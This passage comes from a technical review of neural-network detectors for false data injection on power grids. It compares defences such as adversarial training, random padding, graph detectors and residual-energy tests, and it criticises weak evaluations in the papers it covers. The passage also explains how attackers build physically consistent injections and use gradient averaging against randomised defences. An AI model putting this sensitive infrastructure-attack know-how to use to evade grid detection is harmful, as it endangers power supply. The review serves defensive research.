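A learned detector checks whether the state that fits the readings resembles the states in its training data. In the three-bus triangle, the false readings of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 exactly fit a possible state, but one in which demand at bus 2 is 50 megawatts instead of 20. If demand there has never exceeded 30 megawatts, a network trained on past readings can learn to flag the false ones.

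However, "unusual" is a weaker standard than "impossible", and an attacker can choose among many false states. The sum of two consistent changes is also consistent, because Hc + Hc′ = H(c + c′). If the network would flag an injection, the attacker can add a second consistent change that makes the readings look more ordinary without changing the residual.

The attacker may not even need to know the network. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that learns from past readings how a grid's measurements vary together, without reference to any particular detector. In simulations, the attack evaded ten learned detectors 84 percent of the time on average, and the chi-square version of the residual test 83 percent of the time.

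### Three defences on a 118-bus grid

Li and colleagues simulated a grid with 118 buses and 186 meters that measure line flows. The 186 readings depend on only 117 unknown voltage angles, so an attacker who controls any 70 meters can always find false data consistent with the grid model. The researchers generated 30,000 records, falsified half of them, and trained a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 16 units to detect the false ones. When the false data were not disguised to evade the detector, it classified 98.9 percent of test records correctly and caught 98.6 percent of the false ones.

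In the next tests, the attacker knew the grid and the network, and controlled 75, 80, 85 or 90 randomly chosen meters. The attacker tried to disguise 1,000 false records for each number of meters. The table shows the share that each detector still caught. The ranges for the ordinary and adversarially trained detectors cover three step sizes in the attacker's search, and those for the distilled detectors cover eight versions.

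| Meters controlled | Ordinary detector | Distilled detectors | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1–4% | 1–39% | 6–15% |
| 80 | 11–19% | 6–58% | 43–47% |
| 85 | 4–7% | 0–49% | 61–64% |
| 90 | 4–13% | 4–42% | 62–69% |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs, instead of on the labels "normal" and "false". A setting called the temperature controls how widely the first network's probabilities spread across the two labels. This training makes the second network's output change less when its inputs change slightly. Li and colleagues object that this helps only against small changes, whereas an attacker on a grid can keep altering the data until the detector labels it normal.

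Their results fit that objection, but they also show how much recall depends on luck. Recall did not rise or fall steadily with temperature, averaging 33 percent at a temperature of 1, 17 percent at 2, 38 percent at 50 and 21 percent at 100. A temperature of 1 adds no smoothing, yet that detector caught three times as many false records as the ordinary one did at the same step size. Retraining a network may therefore change its recall by 20 percentage points by chance alone, and a single trained network of each kind is weak evidence for ranking defences.

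The third defence, adversarial-example detection, puts a second network in front of the detector to identify disguised inputs. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish disguised false records from ordinary false ones, but the training did not converge. They explain that both kinds obey the same power-flow equations, so a disguised record is just a special case of a false record.

The explanation is convincing, but an operator doesn't need to tell disguised records from other false ones, since both should raise an alarm. The disguised records only need to be distinguishable from genuine ones. Li and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the data shows genuine and false records in different places, with the disguised records on top of the false ones. Such plots can mislead, but this one suggests that the disguised records still carried some sign of falsification. Afrin (2023), in *On Adversarial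 Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques*, proposes looking for such signs in how much each input contributes to a model's answer, although her work protects networks that estimate the grid's state, not false-data detectors.

### Do the objections to adversarial training hold?

Adversarial training raised recall in all 12 combinations of meters and step size but lowered overall accuracy from 98.9 to 96.5 percent. Li and colleagues still reject it, partly because of the training time, although this was only 11 minutes. They also argue, citing a 2016 study of image classifiers, that adversarial training resists one-step attacks but does poorly against attacks with many steps.

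That describes training on one-step examples fairly, but not adversarial training in general. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-tested nine image defences presented at a single conference as robust to white-box attackers. Its new attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. The attacks did not invalidate the claims for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses many-step attacks. Their model still classified 47 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Li and colleagues also trained a small network, and small networks gain least from this method.

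A better objection is that the attacker in these tests can cancel the original injection, because the threat model allows any consistent change to the controlled readings. The readings are then genuine, so a detector with few false alarms will pass them. If the size of the changes is unlimited, the worst-case recall of any useful detector is therefore close to zero, however it was trained. The 62 to 69 percent in the last row of the table is how often one particular search for an evasive change failed.

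The search seems to have been weak, judging by the recall figures. An attacker with 75 meters can vary a consistent injection in at least 6 independent ways, and one with 90 meters in at least 21. That extra freedom should make evasion easier, but the adversarially trained detector caught a far larger share of the 90-meter attacks than of the 75-meter ones. A better search would probably have found more attacks that evade the detector.

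A more useful measure is how much false data an attacker can get past the detector. Li and colleagues also measured this, using the length of the vector of all injected changes. With 90 meters, successful attacks on the ordinary detector had a length of 166 to 178. Those on the adversarially trained detector had a length of 231 with the smallest steps and 1,496 with the largest. Fewer attacks got through, but those that did could be more than eight times as large. The search probably reached readings far from anything in the training data, where a network's outputs are unreliable. A fixed rule that rejects flows above a line's capacity might catch many of these attacks with very little computation. Li and colleagues do not solve this problem, which also affects their preferred defence.

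### Random padding

That defence gives the network more input slots than there are readings and fills the spare slots with zeros. For each new record, the software randomly sets how many zeros go before the readings and how many go after. For example, four readings in eight slots can start in any of five positions. Each position connects the readings to a different set of first-layer weights, so the random placement in effect selects one of several related networks.

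Suppose the attacker prepares a disguise for one position and it works only there. With m readings and P slots, the detector then catches a share of attacks equal to

1 − 1 / (P − m + 1)

The formula gives 50 percent for one spare slot and 90 percent for nine. In Li and colleagues' simulations, recall under attack rose sharply with the first one or two spare slots and then more slowly. Recall did not match the formula exactly because some disguises also worked in other positions. The paper reports the results under attack only in charts. Without an attack, padding reduced accuracy from 98.9 to about 96 percent and recall from 98.6 to about 95 percent, similar to the reductions from adversarial training.

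The idea came from image recognition. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) randomly resized each image and placed it at a random position inside a larger frame. Many-step attacks built for one placement often failed on another, even when there were only four possible placements.

An attacker who knows about the randomness can instead look for a change that works on average, by calculating the gradient for several random choices at each step and following the average. *Obfuscated Gradients* used this method against the image defence. The defence's designers had reported an accuracy of 32.8 percent under their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the accuracy to zero, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

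The ten-out-of-ten standard matters for a grid because the control centre takes a new reading every few seconds and draws a new padding each time. A disguise that works in every position would keep working, while one that works in only one position out of ten would almost certainly fail within a minute.

Other studies of images reached the same result. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that random input transformations stopped helping once the attacker averaged over ten samples. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the usual number of samples and argues that a fair test must use enough to estimate the defence's average output accurately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for including it.

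Li and colleagues did not test their padding against such an attacker. They acknowledge that one could prepare false data for several positions at once and eventually get past the defence, though they expect this to take more effort and to limit the damage. Both expectations are plausible, since a change that must work in every position is more constrained. But nine spare slots create only ten positions, so an attacker could include all of them without sampling, and ten times the work would not be enough to stop them.

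### Pseudo-feature padding

*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) replaces the zeros with realistic values. Three of Li's co-authors also worked on this successor. A model made of decision trees scores how important each reading is to the classification. Each time the detector runs, the software draws new random values from the normal ranges of the less important readings and adds them to the record as extra inputs.

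Riya and colleagues tested the method on four simulated grids with 1,000 disguised false records. The figures are the percentage caught.

| Detector | 14 buses | 30 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1 | 30.4 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| Distilled | 45.7 | 42.6 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 62.0 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Zero padding | 93.5 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
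| Pseudo-feature padding | 94.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 96.1 |

Riya and colleagues show accuracy without an attack only in charts and describe the loss as negligible. Under attack, accuracy averaged 93.9 percent with the new method and 93.8 percent with plain zeros. With 1,000 records, chance can easily produce a difference of one percentage point, so the experiment shows no benefit from the realistic values.

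It also doesn't support the paper's claim that either kind of padding makes attacks "computationally infeasible", because the attacker knew the network and its training data but not the padding. Riya and colleagues mention an attack by informed attackers on randomised models, but they give no separate results for it and leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their detector classifies a record in 0.9 milliseconds, so 30 random draws, the most that averaging usually uses, would take 27 milliseconds if run one after another. Computing gradients takes somewhat longer, but a control centre samples every two to four seconds.

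The random values also carry little information about whether a record is false, so a well-trained network should learn to ignore them. Padding would then conceal little from an attacker. If the network doesn't ignore the values, they add noise to its output on genuine data. The large gap between padded and unpadded detectors may exist only because the attacks were built for a different network from the one they were tested on.

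Riya and colleagues also represent the padding mathematically, as extra columns added to H. They conclude that a change that left the old residual at zero will generally give a nonzero residual under the new matrix. But extra columns can only enlarge the set of readings that some state can produce. If a = Hc, the enlarged matrix produces the same a when the state variables for the new columns are zero. In any case, the residual test runs on the real readings, before any padding.

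The method is also less "lightweight" than the paper claims. In the paper's own comparison, it took 35 seconds to train, the same as adversarial training, and used three times as many parameters. Three entries in the reference list have placeholder authors, such as "Author, A. and Collaborator, B.", so another team needs to check the paper before anyone relies on it.

None of this proves that padding fails on a grid, because the attacks that defeated it on images did not have to satisfy power-flow equations. But the lead over adversarial training, 94 percent against 61, is the kind of gap that better attacks have closed before. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined an image defence whose designers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and it warns that weak gradient attacks had made such results misleading. (Moving-target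 defence, as in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), is a separate use of unpredictability.)

### Detectors that use the grid's layout

An ordinary neural network receives the readings as a list and must learn from examples which ones are related. A graph neural network also receives the map of the grid, and each layer combines a bus's data with its neighbours'. Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues (2021) introduced such a detector in *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* because falsifying one bus's data should make it inconsistent with the data from neighbouring buses.

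Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks*, compared ordinary and graph detectors with and without adversarial training. They simulated grids of 14, 39 and 118 buses with 180 days of Texas demand patterns. Their tests mixed simple attacks, such as replaying old readings, with varying proportions of evasive ones. The strongest attacker knew the detector, data and grid and falsified readings at the best-connected buses, while the weakest knew none of these and practised on artificial grids. The figures are the percentage of attacks detected.

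| Detector | Strongest attacker, ordinary training | Strongest attacker, adversarial training | Weakest attacker, ordinary training | Weakest attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 51.4 | 54.3 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| Recurrent | 57.5 | 60.7 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Convolutional | 62.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| Graph | 87.8 | 88.8 | 92.2 | 93.7 |

Adversarial training added between 1.0 and 4.4 percentage points. Switching from a convolutional to a graph network added 25.5 points against the strongest attacker, so the choice of network mattered far more than the training method.

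Takiddin and colleagues' best detector is a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, with a memory for earlier readings. It raises an alarm when the rebuilt readings differ too much from the originals. It trained only on genuine data, so every attack was new to it, yet it detected 95.4 percent of attacks from the strongest attacker and 97.1 percent from the weakest. Its false-alarm rates were 4.0 and 2.4 percent, compared with 11.5 and 6.9 percent for the graph network without adversarial training.

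Some of that advantage comes from the memory and other additions. A simpler graph autoencoder without them detected 89.1 percent of attacks from the strongest attacker, only slightly more than the adversarially trained graph network. Takiddin and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack it includes, but they do not report leaving one kind out of the adversarial training and measuring how far recall falls.

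Their results may also be weak evidence about consistent false data. The formulas for their attacks contain no condition that keeps the residual unchanged, so some of the altered readings probably break the laws of power flow, which both a graph detector and the residual test are well placed to detect. The rows for different attackers may also come from different versions of the detectors. The feed-forward detector's false-alarm rate rose from 25.5 percent under simple attacks to 48.6 percent under the strongest evasive ones. False alarms come only from genuine readings, so a new kind of attack should not change their rate unless someone also retrained the detector or moved its threshold.

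### Training an attacker and a detector together

Adversarial training normally uses gradients to search for harmful changes. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) replaces this search with a second network that learns to attack by trial and error. The attacks target the inverters that help keep a grid's frequency steady, rather than state estimation. The attacker can falsify the setting that governs how strongly one inverter responds to a frequency deviation. It is rewarded for disturbing the frequency and penalized when the detector identifies the attacked bus. The detector is rewarded for identifying that bus, or for correctly reporting that there is no attack.

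The simulated grid had ten buses, so the detector chose among 11 answers. Over five separate training runs, it was right 63 to 77 percent of the time against the attacker it had trained with. A detector trained beforehand on randomly generated attacks was right 36 to 61 percent of the time against the same attacker. The comparison favours the first detector because it had already trained against that attacker.

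Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly then tried an attack that the learned attacker had not discovered, which holds the false setting at its most disruptive value throughout. The pre-trained detector did better than the jointly trained one at every bus except number 6, which the learned attacker had targeted most often. The jointly trained detector had become good at detecting the attacks its opponent used most. This time the test favoured the pre-trained detector, because the constant attack resembles the examples it was trained on.

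Starting the joint training from the pre-trained detector rather than random weights recovered most of the loss. The combined detector matched or beat the pre-trained one on the constant attack. Against the new attacker it was trained with, it was right only 33 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 33 percent for the pre-trained detector. The new attacker was harder to detect because its attacks were gentler, causing on average less than half the total frequency disturbance of the earlier attackers.

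## Why do detectors fail on physically consistent false data and on a rearranged grid?

Training can change where a detector sets the boundary between normal and false readings, but it cannot add evidence that the readings lack. Some false data leave no evidence in a single set of readings.

### The information limit

Suppose a grid is in state x, and an attacker makes the control centre receive h(xₐ) + e, where xₐ is some other possible state and e is ordinary meter error. Meters that nobody had tampered with would give the same kind of readings if the grid were in state xₐ. Any test that uses only this one set of readings and the laws of power flow, including one learned by a neural network, therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases. If engineers have set the test to give false alarms at most 5 percent of the time in every possible state, it catches at most 5 percent of these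 attacks.

The false readings in the triangle of three buses are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. Accurate meters would give the same readings if bus 1 generated 160 megawatts and buses 2 and 3 used 50 and 110, so no one could tell from these readings alone that bus 1 really generates 100.

The missing evidence can come from historical data, independent measurements or a change in the grid itself. For example, if the attacker cannot reach the generator's own meter at bus 1, that meter would show an output of 100 megawatts.

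One trusted meter is rarely enough to rule out physically consistent false data. If only bus 1 has trusted metering, an attacker could still make some of bus 2's demand appear to be at bus 3. To rule out all such data, the trusted readings must determine the whole state, which takes at least two readings in the three-bus triangle and 117 in the linear model of the 118-bus grid.

### What training can and cannot change

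A learned detector can use past data to flag unusual states, but how small a false change it can detect depends on how much genuine readings vary. Suppose demand at bus 2 is normally distributed with a mean of 20 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5, and a detector flags the 5 percent of values furthest from the mean. If we ignore meter error, the detector would catch a false addition of 30 megawatts almost every time, but a false addition of 5 megawatts only 17 percent of the time.

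Adversarial training could make the detector flag smaller departures. However, honest readings also include small departures, and catching half of the 5-megawatt additions would cause false alarms on 29 percent of honest readings. Giving the detector more information works better. If it also used the hour and the temperature, it might predict demand with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. It would then catch 71 percent of the 5-megawatt additions, with false alarms on only 5 percent of honest readings.

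Training affects how far physically consistent false data can depart from the true state before a detector flags it. If the attacker picks false states that are as common as the true ones, training on single sets of readings cannot raise recall above the false-alarm rate.

### Detectors that measure distance

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the limit geometrically. Each set of readings is a point in a space with one dimension per meter. The points that possible grid states can produce form a surface, which in the triangle is the plane f12 + f23 = f13. Meter error puts untampered readings slightly off the surface, and the residual measures their distance from it. A false change that moves the readings along the surface does not change the residual.

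Detectors based on autoencoders measure much the same distance, because they compare readings with their reconstructions. Xiao and Weng tested a detector of this kind and the classical residual test on simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, setting both to pass 95 percent of genuine readings. They generated the false readings with a model trained on past readings, without access to the grid's line parameters.

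With false changes of the standard size, the residual test passed 95.1 percent of the false readings and the learned detector passed 96.9 percent. Neither detector did better than chance. With changes three times as large, the figures fell to 92.4 and 94.6 percent, because the attacker's model had learned the surface imperfectly and larger changes strayed further from it. Cutting the attacker's supply of past readings from 1,440 sets to 144 also made the false data easier to catch, so utilities have a reason to guard their archives as well as their live data.

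Xiao and Weng conclude that detector design alone cannot overcome the limit. This is true of detectors that measure distance from the surface, but their experiments do not cover detectors that check whether a state is usual or methods that track readings over time.

### False data that grow slowly

Hoque and colleagues tested two methods that examine the sequence of estimated states to detect false data that satisfy the full AC equations. The time-based method predicts the next value of a phase angle from its recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. An attacker can defeat it by raising the false angle slowly, because the trend soon includes the false growth and the errors shrink.

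The other test models how the whole state normally varies. Loads tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe most of the variation. A 14-bus grid with 27 state variables needs 6 patterns, and a 118-bus grid with 235 needs 8. The test measures how far a new estimate departs from these patterns. A false angle at one bus usually causes a departure, and its size depends on how large the false angle has become, however slowly it grew.

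The figures are the percentage of attacks detected in 50 trials at each speed, with both tests aiming for a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Growth of the false angle per step | 14 buses, time-based | 14 buses, normal patterns | 118 buses, time-based | 118 buses, normal patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.10° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05° | 60 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
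| 0.02° | 10 | 100 | 14 | 48 |

On the larger grid, the pattern test caught the attack in every trial where the false angle grew by at least 0.05° a step, but in fewer than half the trials at 0.02°. Hoque and colleagues suggest that some of the missed attacks may still have been too small to detect when the trial ended. Each trial lasted 40 steps, so a false angle growing by 0.02° a step could not exceed 0.8°. On a line that carries 100 megawatts at an angle difference of 5.7°, that would be an error of about 14 megawatts. The team has not yet calculated how large a false angle must be for the test to detect it on the 118-bus grid.

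The pattern test also raised fewer false alarms. In 90 sequences without an attack, it raised one and the time-based test raised six. If each step took four seconds, that would be about 6 and 36 false alarms a day, although the first figure is very rough because it is based on a single alarm. At the slowest speed, the two tests combined caught 40 percent, less than the pattern test alone.

These attacks changed one angle at a time. On the 14-bus grid, an average of 88 percent of such a change, measured by its squared size after scaling, fell outside the normal patterns. An attacker who coordinated false data at several buses could keep more of the change within those patterns, but Hoque and colleagues did not test such attacks. They also used artificial load patterns. On real grids, holidays, storms and switched lines can break normal patterns without any attack.

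### False readings that fit too well

Attackers who replace meter readings entirely have to make the false readings obey the laws of power flow and include realistic meter error. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that neural networks trained to produce false readings often leave out this error.

These networks learn the part of a meter reading that their inputs can predict and drop the random part. Suppose a meter reports 98, 102, 99 and 101 megawatts on four occasions when the grid is in the same state. A network that must give one value for that state minimises its squared error by outputting 100 each time. Its false readings therefore satisfy the power-flow equations more closely than real readings do.

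In state estimation, bad-data detection uses the residual energy J, the weighted sum of squared residuals. For normal readings, J averages m − n, the number of spare readings. Bad-data detection raises an alarm only when J is too high, because broken meters and crude tampering increase it. Liu and colleagues also raise an alarm when J is too low. They set both thresholds from past normal readings, so the test needs no examples of attacks and no new equipment.

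They tried it against three kinds of network-generated attack. The figures are the percentage detected.

| How the attack produces readings | 14 buses, standard test | 14 buses, two-sided test | 118 buses, standard test | 118 buses, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in all readings from a few | 3 | 93 | 4 | 99 |
| Rebuilds readings with an autoencoder | 1 | 89 | 5 | 99 |
| Combines an autoencoder with a generative network | 5 | 92 | 2 | 99 |

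The two-sided test gave false alarms on about 4 percent of unaltered readings, slightly fewer than the standard test. It works better on larger grids because they have more spare readings. Without an attack, J averages 41 on the 14-bus grid, with a standard deviation of about 9, and 356 on the 118-bus grid, with a standard deviation of about 27. Attacks on the larger grid typically produce values of 8 to 16, far below the normal range. In the triangle, which has one spare reading, J is often close to zero even without an attack, so a low value would not indicate one.

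At one reading every four seconds, a rate of 4 percent would still cause about 860 false alarms a day. If errors are independent from one reading to the next, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to one or two a day.

General-purpose anomaly detectors caught at most 6 percent of the attacks from the same residuals. They flag data far from the centre of the normal range, but these attacks lie closer to the centre than honest readings do. A supervised classifier given 100 labelled examples each of honest and attacked residuals did much better, which shows that the residuals contain evidence of the attacks that a suitable method can detect.

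The two-sided test depends on knowing how meter errors are usually distributed. When Liu and colleagues used meter errors that were not normally distributed, or that were correlated between meters, detection of the autoencoder attack on the 14-bus grid fell to between 70 and 88 percent. Errors in a real grid may well be correlated, for instance when several meters share equipment.

These results are consistent with the information limit, which applies to false readings that carry ordinary meter error. The learned attacks only approximate genuine readings and lack this error, which makes them detectable. The classical attack adds Hc to genuine readings, which preserves their errors and leaves J unchanged, so the two-sided test cannot detect it. An attacker who learned to restore realistic errors might also escape detection, but Liu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

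### Why switching a line misleads a detector

A detector can also fail on genuine data after operators rearrange the grid. H depends on the layout of the lines, so opening a line changes which readings are consistent. Suppose operators open line 2–3 in the triangle while generation and demand stay the same. Bus 1 must then supply bus 2 only over line 1–2 and bus 3 only over line 1–3. The flow drops from 40 to 20 megawatts on line 1–2 and from 20 to 0 on line 2–3, and rises from 60 to 80 on line 1–3.

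A detector trained on the old layout has learned that f12 + f23 = f13. The correct readings from the new layout violate that rule by 60 megawatts, twice as much as the crude attack that changed one reading by 30 megawatts. The detector would probably raise an alarm on every reading until somebody retrained it or gave it the new layout.

The change can also hide attacks. With line 2–3 open, two readings remain for two unknowns, so every pair of values fits some state and the residual is always zero. Bad-data detection then can't catch even a broken meter.

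Training on every layout in advance is impractical. A grid with 186 lines, like the 118-bus test system, has 17,391 layouts with one or two lines out of service, although some of these would split the grid. Adversarial training has the same difficulty because, after the layout changes, some of the altered measurements used to train the detector are no longer physically consistent, and some that are now consistent were not in its training data.

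### A rule that survives a new layout

State estimation already adjusts to a switched line, provided the control centre's software has registered the change. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, therefore let the estimator handle the layout and give the detector only J. For untampered readings with normally distributed errors, J follows the same chi-square distribution in every layout with the same number of spare readings, so a threshold set in one of these layouts has the same false-alarm rate in the others.

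Detectors trained on one layout of a 14-bus grid were tested on that layout and three others, in which lines had been removed, added or both. A neural network trained separately for each layout generated the attacks.

| Detector | F1, layout used in training | F1, averaged across layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on J | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Two-sided threshold from honest readings | 0.972 | 0.972 |
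| Two-sided threshold from the chi-square formula | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Standard one-sided test | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Network trained on raw readings | 0.750 | 0.000 |

The raw-reading detector caught essentially none of the attacks in the new layouts, giving it an F1 score of zero. Training it on up to ten layouts raised its score only to about 0.5. A detector that used every individual residual instead of their total energy also transferred badly, scoring 0.980 in its own layout but between 0.002 and 0.441 in the others. A new layout changes which meters' residuals tend to move together, but not the distribution of their total energy.

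The network trained on J also averaged above 0.98 across layouts on grids of 39, 57 and 118 buses. On the 118-bus grid, the number of spare readings varied from 352 to 360, so the researchers divided J by that number.

The comparison makes raw readings look somewhat worse than they are. With 200 labelled examples of each kind, the raw-reading detector scored only 0.750 before the layout changed. In the noise-deficiency study, a method based on decision trees used half as many examples and scored at least 0.96 on raw readings in four of six cases. A stronger detector's score might have dropped less in a new layout, although the relations between its inputs would still have changed.

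Liu and colleagues also prove that the gap in average energy does not depend on the layout, under certain conditions. The false readings differ from a perfectly consistent set by some error. After scaling each meter's error by its normal size, the variance of this attack error must be at most c in every direction, with c below 1. In other words, it must be less noisy than honest meters. Its squared average, at most b, must also be small, with b below (1 − c)ν, where ν = m − n is the number of spare readings and is the same in every layout. The average energy of honest readings then exceeds that of attacked readings by at least

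(1 − c)ν − b

With ν at 41, c at 0.2 and b at zero, the gap is at least 32.8, so attacked readings average at most 8.2. In the 14-bus simulations, the attacked values clustered near 8. The researchers did not measure c or b, so the results are consistent with the proof but don't confirm that its conditions held. Even with a gap between the averages, the two distributions could overlap enough for a test to miss most attacks.

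The proof applies only to attacks whose readings contain less error than ordinary meter readings. If an attack keeps ordinary meter error, c is 1 and there is no gap. Correlated meter errors are a more immediate problem, since they lowered F1 to about 0.64 in every layout tested. The attacks that the rule does catch are large enough to matter, since they changed the estimated flow on the most affected line by a median of 4.9 megawatts, about 16 percent.

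Another approach learns the grid's consistency rules from recent readings, without knowing H. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the directions in which genuine readings hardly vary and raises an alarm when new readings move in those directions. Li and colleagues show that a common preparation step, rescaling each meter's readings separately, distorts the rules, and they replace it with one that preserves them. The method can detect attackers who have learned the rules imperfectly, but it would miss a perfectly consistent change, which would leave no trace in those directions. They propose updating the rules after a line is switched but report no tests across layouts, so how well the method transfers is unknown.

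### Changing the grid on purpose

Moving-target defence exploits the attacker's dependence on H. The operator alters the reactance of some lines, the property that determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle. Equipment attached to a line can do this without switching the line off. An attacker who still uses the old H then adds changes that no longer fit the grid.

Li and colleagues give the basic calculation for a three-bus grid. Halving the reactance of line 1–2 changes the rule that untampered readings satisfy from f12 + f23 = f13 to 0.5 × f12 + f23 = f13. The attack that raises f12 and f13 by 0.3 each satisfies the original rule but violates the new one by 0.15.

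How much this helps depends on the size of the change. The table continues the triangle example, with meter errors of 2 megawatts and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Its cost figures are based on assumed values of 45 megawatts for the limit on line 1–2 and $20 per megawatt-hour for the extra cost of replacing generation at bus 1 with generation at bus 2.

| Reactance of line 1–2 | Flow on line 1–2 before any correction | Chance of catching the attack in one reading | Extra cost |
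|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 MW | 5% | None |
| 20% lower | 42.9 MW | 45% | None |
| 50% lower | 48 MW | Over 99% | $75 an hour |

Lower reactance draws more power onto the line. At 50 percent, the flow would exceed the limit, so the operator has to move 3.75 megawatts of generation to the more expensive unit. Changing the reactance might cost nothing on a grid with spare line capacity, but could cost much more on a congested one. Small changes cost little, but the mismatch may stay within ordinary meter error.

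No matter which reactances the operator changes, some attacks stay hidden. In the triangle, raising f23 and f13 by the same amount satisfies both the old rule and the new one, because neither change involves line 1–2. Altering the other lines as well would expose that attack but leave another hidden. In the linear model, a grid with L lines and n unknown angles always has at least 2n − L independent changes to the readings that fit both the old and the new H. The minimum is one in the triangle and 48 in a 118-bus grid with 186 lines and 117 unknown angles. Adding meters at the buses does not lower this number, because the power entering and leaving a bus must balance whatever the reactances are. Changing the reactance of a line that belongs to no loop does not help either, since the line's flow depends only on generation and demand.

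The protection also lasts only until the attacker learns the new H. If H changed often, an attacker who learns from past readings would have less useful data, and Xiao and Weng's results suggest that the false readings would then be easier to catch. But the operator's own training data would also become outdated, so a detector trained on raw readings might need retraining after every deliberate change.

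A detector that uses only J should perform better. Altering a reactance does not change the number of readings or unknowns, so the distribution of J for genuine readings stays the same as long as the estimator receives the new value. Liu and colleagues' transfer tests covered removed and added lines but not altered reactances, so a J-only detector still needs to be tested on altered reactances.

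## How well do fault-diagnosis models withstand noise, missing signals and attack?

Operators usually know in advance when they will switch a line, but a fault changes the grid without warning. A protection relay has milliseconds to respond, whereas a false-data detector has a few seconds.

### The tasks and their deadlines

Fault diagnosis means detecting a fault, classifying its type, and locating it. Most customer outages begin in distribution networks, according to *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026), so their length depends largely on how quickly someone finds and isolates the fault there.

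Grids carry power on three conductors, called phases. A fault's type describes which phases it involves and whether it involves the ground: one phase and the ground, two phases, two phases and the ground, or all three phases. Models diagnose faults from waveforms, which record the voltage and current on each phase thousands of times a second. When one phase touches the ground, its current usually rises and its voltage falls, while the other two phases change less.

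Conventional relays apply fixed rules to the same signals. According to *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), an overcurrent relay trips when the current passes a set limit, a differential relay responds to an imbalance between currents, and a distance relay measures impedance, the ratio of voltage to current. A line's impedance grows with its length, so the ratio shows how far away the fault is. If a line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre and a relay at one end measures 16,000 volts and 2,000 amperes during a fault, the ratio is 8 ohms and the fault is 20 kilometres away. The relay needs both measurements, because the same voltage with a current of 1,000 amperes would put the fault 40 kilometres away.

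Fault detection has the tightest deadline because a large fault current can damage equipment in a fraction of a second. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) gives its models 10 to 50 milliseconds of data, or half a cycle to two and a half cycles on a 50-hertz grid. Locating a fault can take minutes if the result only guides a repair crew.

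### Missed faults and false trips

If a relay misses a fault, the current keeps flowing until a backup relay disconnects a larger part of the grid. A false trip disconnects healthy equipment. Most transmission grids can withstand the loss of one line, but if many relays run the same model, a single disturbance could trip several of them at once. Engineers call a relay dependable if it rarely misses a fault and secure if it rarely trips without one. A more sensitive relay is usually more dependable but less secure.

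Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, measured false trips and missed faults separately. They used 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt double line, with voltages and currents from eight relay locations. Each detector examined the latest 20 milliseconds of data and made a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers set every detector to trip falsely in about 0.1 percent of the decisions it made when there was no fault, then compared how often the detectors missed faults.

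| Detector | Decisions missed during a fault | Decisions missed at fault onset | Median delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of detected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.007% | 2.1% | 1.3 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Convolutional network | 0.008% | 10.8% | 1.5 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Logistic regression | 1.99% | 29.3% | 1.8 ms | 14.0 ms |
| Simple current-imbalance rule | 38.3% | 99.97% | 10.2 ms | 20.7 ms |

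All three learned detectors scored above 0.999 on AUC, a summary measure on which 1 is perfect, yet logistic regression missed about 280 times as many decisions as the decision trees. The simple rule looks for imbalance between the phases, so it misses most faults that affect all three phases equally. The rule is much more limited than a complete relay, so the comparison doesn't show that learned detectors beat conventional protection. The delays also exclude computing, communication and the time a circuit breaker needs to open.

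Most false trips came just after a fault had ended, while the waveforms were still settling. Reducing these false trips caused the decision trees and the convolutional network to miss more faults.

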